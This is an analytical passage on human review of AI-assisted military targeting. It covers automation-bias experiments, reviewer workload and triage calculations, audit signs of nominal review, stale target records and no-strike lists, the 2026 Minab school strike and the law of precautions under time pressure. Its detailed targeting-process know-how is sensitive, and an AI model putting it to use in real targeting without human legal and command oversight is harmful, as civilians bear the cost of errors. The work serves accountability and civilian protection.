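In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries. To match the cadets, they limited the public sample to people aged 25 or under who had attended university. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers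 randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

They measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%, but the denominators include rounds in which the AI was right. Among rounds in which it was wrong, the estimates, adjusted for age, sex, AI background and skill at the task, were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

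The cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kahn and colleagues conclude that training may reduce excessive trust without reducing excessive distrust. But the percentages are probably a poor measure of distrust. The paper describes counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, yet its total for cadets is 516, close to the roughly 524 rounds in which they should have received AI advice of any kind (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, advice in four of the nine experimental conditions). The study also defines following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and changed nothing would seem to count as having rejected good advice. The percentages could therefore miss a real difference between the groups.

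The cadets also changed their answers more often when the source was described as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a tested source would be sensible outside the laboratory, but the researchers had set the correctness of the advice at random, so the label did not indicate which advice was right. An official certificate for targeting software could influence reviewers in the same way long after the software or the battlefield had changed.

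There are other reasons to be cautious about comparing the cadets with the public. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets contacted took part. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. Cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing. People who can see the correct answer have less reason to change their answer, but the difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

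The experimental task also differs from target review in ways that probably make the results look better than they would in a headquarters. Participants formed their own view before they saw the advice, whereas a reviewer sees the machine's nomination first. Wrong advice was also common. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better targeting software could therefore leave reviewers less able to catch its remaining mistakes. The design could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert. Review by exception is particularly prone to these errors because reviewers open only what the system flags.

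Participants deferred more in the two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which asked them to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and in both experiments participants reversed their identifications when it disagreed. The robot's physical presence made no difference, and the most humanlike on-screen version earned only modestly more trust than the least humanlike. One possible reason the cadets deferred less is that they could check the advice in the easier rounds. If so, reviewers would resist a bad nomination better with the original imagery and reports than with only a summary.

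Reviewers' backgrounds also affect how they respond to an algorithm's advice. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), the larger study from which the public sample came, surveyed 9,000 adults. Their responses to advice depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be. Automation bias also varied with experience of AI in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge tend to be overconfident. A short course on the software might therefore worsen new reviewers' judgement before improving it.

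People can distrust a machine on some kinds of question and trust it on others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants received advice from a robot or a human. Many doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none of those with the robot said they had followed it blindly. One found it "useful for intel" but did "not particularly trust it for advice". People's accounts of their own reasoning are weak evidence of what influenced them. But if reviewers do think this way, they may question a machine's recommendation on whether to strike but accept its identification of what a building is used for, which vetting is meant to test.

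Too much distrust of automated systems can also kill people. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A reviewer who has seen many false alarms could similarly dismiss a correct warning that a building is a clinic.

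### What each remedy gives up

Hiring more reviewers keeps the two-hour review but costs money, and the new reviewers may not know enough. Someone who has never studied the enemy's fuel system can check that a folder's fields agree with one another but can't tell if they are all wrong. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let commands share the writing of folders with other intelligence centres and advise arranging this well before a crisis. Commands could borrow reviewers in the same way, though a war that strains one headquarters may also strain the centres lending the reviewers.

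Triage by risk gives more time to the nominations most likely to be wrong or to harm civilians. In the illustration of 400 nominations and 240 reviewer-hours, suppose that 20 nominations are wrong, and that a two-hour review catches 80% of errors, a 36-minute review 40% and an eight-minute review 10%. Giving every nomination 36 minutes catches eight of the 20 errors. If the staff instead spend two hours on each of the 100 nominations rated riskiest, they have eight minutes for each of the other 300. This catches 12 or 13 errors if the sorting puts 15 of them in the top 100, but only five or six if the sorting is no better than chance. To beat equal treatment, the sorting has to put at least nine of the errors in the top 100.

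Nominations should not be sorted by a software score if the same model made them, because its confident mistakes would get only eight minutes of review. It would be safer to sort by features that the model's confidence does not affect, such as dual use, homes nearby or dependence on a single source. Even good triage leaves most targets with very little review, and commanders should admit that they are accepting this risk.

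Batch approval saves the time spent on separate decisions, but reviewers still need time to read. It suits targets that share the same evidence, such as 30 bunkers on one military base, because the reviewer can study the base once. But one mistaken belief about the base makes all 30 approvals wrong. An approver also needs to be able to remove one entry without holding up the rest, or the delay will discourage them from refusing it.

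Automated pre-checks sacrifice the least scrutiny. Software can find missing fields, duplicates, coordinates that fall on the wrong building, and contradictions between two parts of a folder. If this took 30 minutes off a two-hour review, the ten reviewers could handle 160 targets a day instead of 120, still far short of 400. Pre-checks cannot detect an error in the database that both the nomination and the check rely on, and reviewers may read a row of green ticks as a judgement that the target is valid.

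A command can also accept fewer nominations. The limit of about 20 targets per vetting session already has this effect. If its aircraft can strike only 200 targets a day, a command gains little by rushing reviews of 400. Staff could rank the nominations and review them in order until time ran out, leaving the rest to wait or lapse. Some of those would be good targets that the force would lose the chance to strike.

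### Signs that review has become nominal

An auditor checking how long reviews took can start with the duty roster. If ten reviewers were on duty at all hours and the command approved 400 targets in a day, the average review cannot have lasted more than 36 minutes, even if individual records list longer times. Approvals time-stamped a few seconds apart may mean that an officer signed a batch after reading the folders, so the auditor also needs to know when each folder was opened and closed. Review times became a public issue after reports that operators in Gaza had only seconds for each decision, a claim that Kahn and colleagues consider likely incorrect.

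A low refusal rate can mean that nominations are accurate or that reviewers are not checking them properly. Suppose again that one nomination in 20 is wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. They would refuse 4% of nominations, and a run of 100 approvals would happen by chance less than 2% of the time (0.96¹⁰⁰). Such a run suggests that the reviewers have stopped checking properly, unless the nominations have become much more accurate. A refusal rate that falls as the daily volume rises is more suspicious than a low rate alone. A full second review of a random sample would help to show whether nominations have improved or checking has weakened.

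The vetting records offer several other signs:

- more abstentions and missing votes, particularly if nobody told the commander about the missing ones;
- expedited requests for targets that nobody struck for weeks afterwards;
- sessions far larger than 20 targets, each with the same sentence as justification;
- identical comments on unrelated targets;
- validations with an earlier date than the votes that should have informed them.

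Each of these can have an innocent explanation. For example, agencies abstain when they have no evidence about a target, and in a new theatre of war they will have none about many targets. That explanation is less convincing when abstentions rise only on the busiest days.

Errors found after approval are a better test of the review than its paperwork. Crews and the staff who run the day's flying sometimes cancel a strike because the object is not what the folder describes. If those cancellations rise while reviewers refuse fewer targets, reviewers are missing mistakes they used to catch. A command can count both from its existing records if it logs the reason for each cancellation.

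## Keeping target records and no-strike lists current

A careful reviewer can still approve the wrong target, because the target folder may describe a building as it was ten years ago. Vetting and validation depend on the command's records unless somebody looks for newer evidence, and both those records and the no-strike lists that should protect schools and hospitals go out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles struck a primary school in the town of Minab that US records apparently still classed as a military facility.

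### How a target record ages

The parts of a target record go out of date at different speeds. A launcher's position can be wrong within minutes, and staff know this. A fixed site keeps the same coordinates for decades while its function, occupants and neighbours change. If an army leaves one block of a barracks and the town opens a clinic there, the record still has the right coordinates and a recognisable photograph, but the wrong function. Staff have little reason to doubt the record because most of it is correct.

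Errors accumulate in a long target list even when sites change slowly. At a hypothetical rate of 0.5% of fixed sites changing use each year, about 4.9% of the records would be wrong after ten years without an update (1 − 0.995¹⁰), or 49 in a list of 1,000. Most of the changed sites would probably be derelict or serve another military purpose, but if one in 50 of them had become a school or a clinic, the list would contain about one such building.

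The date on a record can also mislead. If an analyst corrects a spelling in 2025, a record based on evidence from 2013 gets a 2025 date. A model that redrafts every folder overnight can do this to a whole database. New photographs do not make an entry more current until somebody compares them with it. Staff therefore need to record when someone last checked the target's function, separately from when anyone last edited the file.

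### Revalidation

Neither US nor NATO doctrine treats a target's approval as permanent. But US doctrine calls for another review only after "considerable time", so the command decides how long to wait.

Commands can revalidate records at fixed intervals, after a relevant event, or just before a strike. Checks at fixed intervals take little staff time in peacetime. If a command holds 10,000 records and spends half an hour checking each one every two years, it needs 2,500 hours a year, which is less than two full-time analysts. Sites that turn out to have changed would take longer. Checks after an event, such as new construction, can be quicker, but they work only if the person who notices the construction can get it into the record. A check just before the strike uses the newest evidence but comes when staff are busiest. Half an hour on each of 1,000 first-day targets comes to 500 hours, or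 about two days for the ten round-the-clock reviewers in the earlier illustration.

Staff who cannot update every record could rank them by multiplying the chance that a site's function has changed by the number of people likely to be there. An old compound in the middle of a town would then rank well above a remote radar. Ranking by threat would put mobile missile units first, but those normally get a new look anyway, because a sensor has to find a mobile target before anyone can shoot. A fixed site may get none, since a cruise missile can fly to stored coordinates with no crew to notice children in the yard.

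### How no-strike entries work

Each no-strike entry starts with someone who recognises a protected object, such as an analyst studying a town or an aid organisation that shares the location of its clinic. Staff then record what the object is, where it is and how they know. Much of this work belongs in peacetime planning, but a drone crew pursuing an emerging target can also find a school and prompt a new entry that day. A building that nobody reported has no entry, so the absence of a match is weak evidence that a target is military.

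Staff or software have to match the no-strike list to the targets by position. Suppose a school's entry is a single point taken from its street address, 80 metres from the classrooms. A search within 50 metres of an aimpoint on the classrooms would miss the school. A search within 100 metres would find it, but would cover four times the area and return roughly four times as many entries, most of them irrelevant in a dense town. Outlines of buildings and their grounds work better than points, but somebody has to draw them and update them when the site changes.

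Staff have reason to compare the target list with the no-strike list when they develop a target, validate it, and estimate collateral damage, and again before launch, because both lists change in between. Comparing 1,000 targets with 50,000 protected sites takes 50 million distance calculations, which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds. A command could repeat the whole check every time anyone edits either list.

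Records are harder to handle when they contradict each other, as when one database lists a building as a barracks and another lists it as a school. A program that always uses the official target database in such cases will discard the only warning that the building may be a school. An obsolete no-strike entry protects an empty clinic and deprives the force of a target, but an obsolete target record can lead to a strike that kills everyone in the building. That is a good reason to hold off striking any such target until a person has resolved the contradiction.

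### The Minab school before the war

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school was next to a compound belonging to a missile brigade of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as part of one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, Straight Arrow News reported. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* dates the end of the building work to 2017 and describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. These details are the best-supported part of the account because anyone can check them against commercial imagery.

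Most of what the public knows about the American side comes from anonymous officials. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes. Bloomberg had already reported in June 2026 that one analyst noticed them as early as 2019 and logged remarks in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. Aydogan (2026), who summarised a CNN investigation for the Turkish agency Anadolu, similarly reports that the finding never reached the main targeting database or decision-makers.

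The Pentagon has two such databases: the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) and the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), a newer platform that uses AI and should eventually replace MIDB. Straight Arrow News, also relaying CNN, traces the old intelligence to these databases but does not make clear which one held the Minab entry. A newer database would not by itself have corrected the entry, because copying old records also copies their mistakes. Somebody would have had to connect the new database to the system that held the analyst's remarks.

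These accounts do not establish whether the school was on the no-strike list. If it was, staff either skipped the comparison or overrode it. If it was not, even a perfect comparison would not have stopped the strike.

### Warnings and a short deadline

According to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's target-development software carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review. Three people familiar with the decisions said senior commanders approved some of those targets anyway. Two of them attributed this to "expediency" and said it contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report. According to Aydogan's summary, much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first, and the war began before they finished the rest.

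According to the Los Angeles Times, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the final days of February, which left less time to settle the targets. Planners looked for strikes that might paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guards' navy was a priority. Staff entered the Minab site, still classified as a Guards facility, into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. Staff had needed hours to prepare such lists in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes.

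Assembling a list is separate from examining each folder, so the minutes it took to assemble the list do not show how long anyone spent on the Minab site. Still, people who spend hours assembling a list look at its entries and may notice an odd one. A command that uses software to assemble the list has to arrange separately for people to look at the entries.

The officials also said that some staff at US Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that the company is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users often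 come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

### The strike and the death toll

The missiles hit between 10.30 and 11.30 a.m. during the school week. United Nations investigators, quoted in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base. The first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor, and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first strike. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile. In WBOI's broadcast interview *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), the journalist Jeremy Scahill recounts how a preschool teacher led her five- and six-year-olds into the street and told them not to look back at the burning building.

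Counts of the dead differ. The most detailed comes from Minab's general prosecutor, who announced a final toll of 156 in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Drop Site News, which interviewed parents, teachers and rescuers, published the same totals for the dead, the children and the teachers. The UN investigators gave at least 156. Amnesty International could not confirm any figure in March because it had no access to the site, but later also gave 156, including 120 children.

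Iranian state media reported at least 182 people killed, 168 of them children and 14 of them teachers. That figure may come from a misreading, because the 168 reported dead that UN human rights chief Volker Türk cited in late March included pupils, teachers and school staff (OHCHR, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gives more than 165. Many reports describe the school as a girls' school, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls.

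### The inquiry

President Trump at first suggested that Iran had hit the school. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States responsible, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Pentagon staff knew within hours. A fuller investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the investigation, and in May he promised Congress transparency. By June senators were trying to block travel money for Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, until the Pentagon submitted the results.

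In September officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers meant to withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). Bloomberg's sources said the investigators had blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overuse of AI. Publicly, the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and a Senate draft would also seek to compel the report's release.

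After the elections, Representative Thomas Massie read out articles of impeachment against Hegseth that cite Minab, as Tehran Times' *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war* reported. The impeachment articles are accusations and do not replace the missing report. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing The Atlantic, reported in Russian on 22 November that nobody had yet officially named the causes of the strike.

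### Legal assessments

In March, Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) called the strike unlawful and urged the United States to investigate it as a war crime, because US forces did not appear to have taken all feasible precautions. Amnesty International took the same view of the precautions, and also wanted Iran to move civilians away from military sites where feasible. Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), in the journal Just Security, treated the strike as a failure that the law of armed conflict obliges forces to learn from.

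The most serious finding came on 17 September, when the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The Human Rights Council had created the mission in 2022 to investigate the suppression of protests in Iran. According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the mission considered the school clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use. It also found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base.

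The mission concluded that the United States had acted recklessly, "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". This is not a finding that commanders knew the building was a school, and the mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than a criminal conviction requires. YAC News lists the mission's evidence as 73 interviews, satellite imagery, videos, photographs, munitions analysis and official Iranian statements. If the mission had no American targeting files, its conclusion about the commanders' awareness was an inference.

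CNN's account, if accurate, would strengthen that inference, because a commander who overrides a warning about an old record has been told of a risk. A defence lawyer could reply that a general warning on hundreds of old records indicates only a small risk for each. With the invented rates above, about one record in 1,000 would wrongly list a school or clinic as a target. It is arguable whether that is a "substantial" risk for a single target, but an officer who approves all 1,000 should expect to hit one school or clinic.

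### A fixed target under a deadline

The school was a fixed site, and its change of use had been visible from above for almost ten years. Staff had put it on a prepared list, so the failure occurred in deliberate targeting, which should allow more time for checks. The attackers created the pressure by choosing the date of the attack and the size of the opening strikes. Of the five cases discussed under classification, Minab most resembles the old depot that a model moves up the ranking, because the site became a first-day target on old evidence.

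Commanders had a reason to hit the active base on the first morning, because missile units might disperse. That risk was a much weaker reason to hit a building whose function nobody had confirmed for years, and they could have delayed that strike until someone had looked at a recent image.

The UN mission's report, however, states that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it adequately. If so, some of the urgency did come from the target, because the commander could have left. The old record may still have mattered, because staff who believed that the building belonged to the Guards would have found a report of a commander there plausible. Even with only an hour to act, they could have compared the building with a satellite image from 2018.

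### Which explanation fits best

Old data is the best-supported explanation. Satellite images confirm the change of use, and CNN and Bloomberg both report that the targeting record missed it. If someone had attached the 2019 remarks to the record, the school would probably not have been on the target list. The remedies would be to connect the databases and check records routinely in peacetime. But if the warnings existed, old data cannot be the whole explanation, because staff would have known which records to doubt.

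Haste would explain why commanders went ahead, and the remedy would take fairly little effort. A command could keep flagged targets off the first day's list until somebody has looked at a recent image. If half of 1,000 targets carried a flag and each took 30 minutes to review, ten reviewers on duty at all times would finish in about a day. The evidence about motive is thin, however, since it comes from two anonymous sources. The commanders may also have seen the same warning so often that they stopped noticing it. Software that ranked old records by signs of change, such as a new wall or a second gate, would give them a more specific warning.

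Staff cuts are a plausible cause, but nobody has been able to test this. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon had dismantled most of its programme for reducing civilian harm, and that no one from the programme's teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials also blamed a decision to leave the teams out of planning, so restoring the posts might have achieved little on its own. They left open whether a review would have raised doubts. It probably would have if reviewers had mapped the area from current imagery, but probably not if they had relied on the same database.

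Misplaced trust in software is harder to reconcile with the other explanations. If commanders saw the warnings and set them aside, their trust in Maven hardly mattered, and a better program would have made little difference. If the warnings were in a database but never appeared in Maven, staff may have taken their absence as proof that somebody had checked. Some people could have ignored the warnings while others never saw them. The officials who talked to reporters also have interests in how the failure is explained, since blaming databases and software spares commanders, while blaming the deadline or the cuts implicates political leaders. CNN and Bloomberg may share some sources, so the agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

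On the present evidence, the old record made the mistake possible. If CNN's sources are right, the decision to proceed despite the warnings then caused it. Neither the record nor the decision required AI. Software probably contributed mainly by shortening the time in which a person might have looked at the entry.

Software could also have caught the mistake. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that after the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The functions have reportedly caught some anomalies, but a command cannot tell whether to rely on them without knowing how many they miss. The command could find out by planting 50 records that it knows are out of date and counting how many the software flags. It would also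 need to tell reviewers the result so they do not have to guess what the software checks.

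## Legal review and precautions when time is short

A short list of duties in the law of armed conflict determines whether a headquarters that skips a check on a target has broken the law or only made a poor decision. The same duties bind a staff that spends months planning a strike on a fuel depot and one that has minutes to hit a missile launcher.

### The duties on both routes

Most of the duties appear in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross has also compiled rules that it considers customary, meaning that they bind even states that have not joined the treaty.

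| Duty | Additional Protocol I | Customary rule | Limited to what is "feasible"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians | Article 57(1) | 15 | No |
| Verify that the target is a military objective | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 | Yes |
| Choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm | Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 | Yes |
| Refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 and 18 | The assessment is, under Rule 18, but the prohibition is not |
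| Cancel or suspend the attack if the target proves not to be military, or the expected harm proves excessive | Article 57(2)(b) | 19 | Only in the customary rule |
| Warn civilians whom the attack may affect | Article 57(2)(c) | 20 | No, but staff may omit the warning if circumstances do not permit it |
| Where several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least | Article 57(3) | 21 | No, but it applies only when there is a choice |

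The duties to verify the target and choose the weapon fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The duty to cancel is not limited to them, so it also applies to the crew. The choice of weapon affects how long anyone can act on new facts. A crew steering its own bomb can still divert it into an empty field if a bus appears, which is impossible with an unguided rocket once it has been fired.

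The United States signed the protocol but has never ratified it, and it disputes parts of the Red Cross study. It still accepts the core duties through the Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*. Articles of War's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), an essay by an artillery officer in the Texas National Guard for a forum hosted at West Point, highlights four of the manual's rules. US forces must attack only military objectives, refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, take feasible precautions, and assess the available information in good faith. The manual also lists ways to verify a target, such as comparing it with the no-strike list, gathering more information and reviewing earlier approvals at reasonable intervals, which staff apparently failed to do for the school in Minab. Since July 2023 it has also required commanders to presume that people and objects are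 protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A dispute over whether there was time for precautions would therefore be much the same for US forces as for those of a state that has joined the protocol.

### What "feasible" means

Article 57 does not use the terms "deliberate" or "dynamic". The two kinds of targeting differ in law mainly because which precautions are "feasible" depends on the circumstances, including the time and information available.

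The usual definition of feasible precautions comes from two treaties on mines and incendiary weapons, both of which the United States has joined. It covers precautions that are "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (*Israel Law Review*), Wolf (2025) interprets this to mean that a precaution is feasible, and therefore compulsory, if its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages. The benefit is the number of civilians the precaution would save. The disadvantages may be delay, extra staff, more risk to troops or a greater chance that the target escapes.

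Most rules of war do not allow this kind of weighing. Wolf points out that a state cannot argue that it is too expensive to refrain from deliberately attacking civilian objects. He also distinguishes the feasibility test, which concerns one extra precaution at a time, from the proportionality rule, under which civilian harm must not be "excessive" compared with the advantage of the whole attack.

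The same duty requires more checking for the depot than for the launcher. A fresh satellite image of the depot takes perhaps a day to get and may reveal that a school has opened next door, so staff must get one. Waiting a day for an image of the launcher would mean losing it, so staff may rely on the drone's camera. The Articles of War essay on counterfire (shelling the guns that have just fired at one's own troops) reaches the same conclusion from the US manual. The manual sets no separate minimum for fast strikes, and crews answering incoming fire may take fewer precautions if they act in good faith. When staff are looking for guns that have not yet fired, or striking from a plan, they have more time, so the law requires more precautions.

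Flanagan (2021), who tested the US-led coalition's operations in west Mosul and Raqqa against the feasibility standard, likewise treats it as flexible. This flexibility also makes the standard hard to enforce, because to show a breach, an investigator has to establish what the staff could have done that day, which usually means obtaining the attacker's own records.

### What a shortage of time leaves unchanged

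Time pressure can excuse fewer checks, but it does not make an unverified object a lawful target. Under Articles 50(1) and 52(3) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian, or whether a house or school is being used for military purposes, must treat the person or building as civilian. If staff cannot resolve that doubt before the opportunity to strike passes, they have to let it pass.

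The treaty does not say how much doubt is enough. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, suggests that armed forces could express it as a probability. He gives 80% certainty as an example of a threshold and 50% as the lowest defensible one, since below that a target is more likely to be civilian than military. The invented classifier described earlier was right about only 48% of the people it flagged, so its flag alone would not meet Vestner's lowest threshold. Even at exactly 80% certainty, about 60 of every 300 strikes would hit the wrong person or building.

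Blank (2025), in *The Law of Armed Conflict*, concludes that forces have the same duties of proportionality and precaution even after losing the technology they normally use to apply them. A staff without its satellite feed may have fewer feasible ways to check a target, but it still has to decide whether it knows enough to attack. The same reasoning should apply to a staff that is short of time.

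The order of the checks matters too. Articles of War's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), by the lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, accuses states of going straight to proportionality and accepting some civilian harm without first taking the slower precautions the law requires. An estimate of civilian harm is reliable only if staff have identified the target correctly. If a record describes a school as a barracks, staff will count the hundred people inside as soldiers and estimate no civilian deaths, and software that calculates collateral damage in seconds would make the same error faster.

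### Urgency of a force's own making

Everyone in the debate accepts that a crew with eight minutes to strike a launcher need only take the precautions possible in that time. They disagree about whether the same allowance applies to a headquarters that picks the date of its own offensive and schedules 900 strikes for the first day, leaving its reviewers two minutes for each fixed target.

The argument that the duty shrinks starts from the definition of "feasible," which refers to the circumstances at the time. At the time of approval, the reviewer has only two minutes. The definition makes no exception for circumstances that the attacker created. Such an exception could make almost any surprise attack unlawful, because every offensive creates some time pressure for the side that launches it.

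*Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a Human Rights Watch briefing for United Nations talks in Geneva that June, accepts that the feasibility of precautions depends on context and operational constraints. But it argues that a force should not be able to "manufacture the very time pressure that it then invokes". On this view, a commander who chooses a method that uses AI and shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time to excuse missing precautions.

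This argument is appealing because otherwise a force could avoid most of its duty to verify targets by buying faster software. But its legal support is weaker, since the briefing cites an academic article for it rather than a judgment or a statement by a state. The phrase "should not be able to" also sounds more like a claim about what the law ought to be than what it is.

The military reply is that speed itself has value. Enemy aircraft disperse after the first night, guns that survive the morning shell troops in the afternoon, and a short campaign may kill fewer people than a long one. Hart makes a similar argument for striking artillery faster than people can decide. Military necessity does not normally justify breaking a rule, but the word "feasible" in the rule on precautions explicitly allows for military considerations. Wolf includes slower operations and a delayed launch among the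 drawbacks that a state may weigh.

That reply is strong for guns and launchers but much weaker as a defence of a whole day's schedule. Article 57 binds those who plan an attack as well as those who approve it. The reviewer with two minutes may have done everything feasible, but the commander who set the schedule had weeks to start the reviews earlier or plan fewer strikes. Wolf's analysis supports this because it applies the duty to the choice of method as well as to the individual target. If a slower method of classifying people produces fewer false positives (civilians wrongly marked as targets), a force has to consider whether it is feasible.

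Suppose a staff has 300 targets to review and 80 reviewer-hours a day. Reviews of 16 minutes would clear the list in one day, and reviews of 48 minutes would take three. Assume that the short reviews leave 12 wrong targets on the list and the long ones leave three. The longer reviews then prevent nine mistaken strikes but delay 200 attacks by a day or two. If 100 of the targets are parked aircraft and missile units that will scatter by the next morning, the staff can spend the first day's 80 hours giving those 48-minute reviews and leave the bridges and depots for later. A commander who wants to strike a bridge sooner then needs a reason it cannot wait, which might be that enemy tanks will cross it that night.

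The text fits this approach better than either extreme. Under it, planners may set a fast tempo but are responsible for the time this takes away. No authoritative ruling has yet settled the question, and a government could still argue in good faith that only the circumstances on the day count.

Software can also make an ordinary moment look urgent. Wolf discusses *+972 Magazine*'s report that an Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?" alerted operators when a listed man reached his home, where forces then attacked him. The facts are disputed, but if the report is right, the alert made his time at home look like a brief opportunity, although he had been elsewhere earlier that day and would have gone out again. Wolf observes that attacking him at home appears to maximise harm to others, which makes the duty to choose methods that minimise such harm relevant.

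Nasu (2025) distinguishes how forces apply the law during operations, through training and supervision by commanders, from how outside reviewers apply it afterwards. If the attacker created the urgency, those reviewers need to examine the planning decisions as well as what happened in the minutes before the strike. A command that records why it chose the date and the number of strikes has a defence if its reasons are good.

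### Precautions that need no extra minutes

Some of the most useful precautions come long before time is short. Wolf divides verification with decision-support systems into stages. Lawyers and commanders first decide which class of people or objects they may attack. They then choose a method for finding members of that class, the features that identify them, and the score that counts as a match. Software proposes individuals, a person confirms or rejects them, and the force identifies and locates each one. He argues that the duty to do everything feasible applies at every stage, because carelessness at any of them can kill civilians.

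As a first precaution, he recommends measuring how often the features give false positives. Without that figure, nobody can estimate how much another safeguard would help. Halving the errors prevents 100 mistakes in every 1,000 proposals if two in ten are wrong, but only five if one in 100 is wrong. A safeguard that halves errors could therefore be compulsory for the worse system and optional for the better one, even if the military disadvantage is the same.

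The match threshold is harder to set. In another of Wolf's examples, 99% of the people who show every chosen feature are real targets, but only half of the real targets show every feature. A force that requires a full match makes few mistakes but misses half of the real targets. If it accepts a 90% match, it finds more of them but wrongly marks more civilians. Commanders can set the threshold in peacetime, so a lack of time during an operation doesn't justify leaving it unexamined.

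A reviewer can also check information that the software did not use. Operators of Lavender, a system reported to have scored Gaza residents for membership of armed groups, reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking that the person was male. This check catches only women nominated by mistake, and a model trained on known male fighters probably nominates few women. Checking whether the man's phone had changed hands would take longer but might catch far more errors.

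### What a legal adviser does on each route

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. It does not set a ratio of lawyers to targets or require a lawyer to approve each strike.

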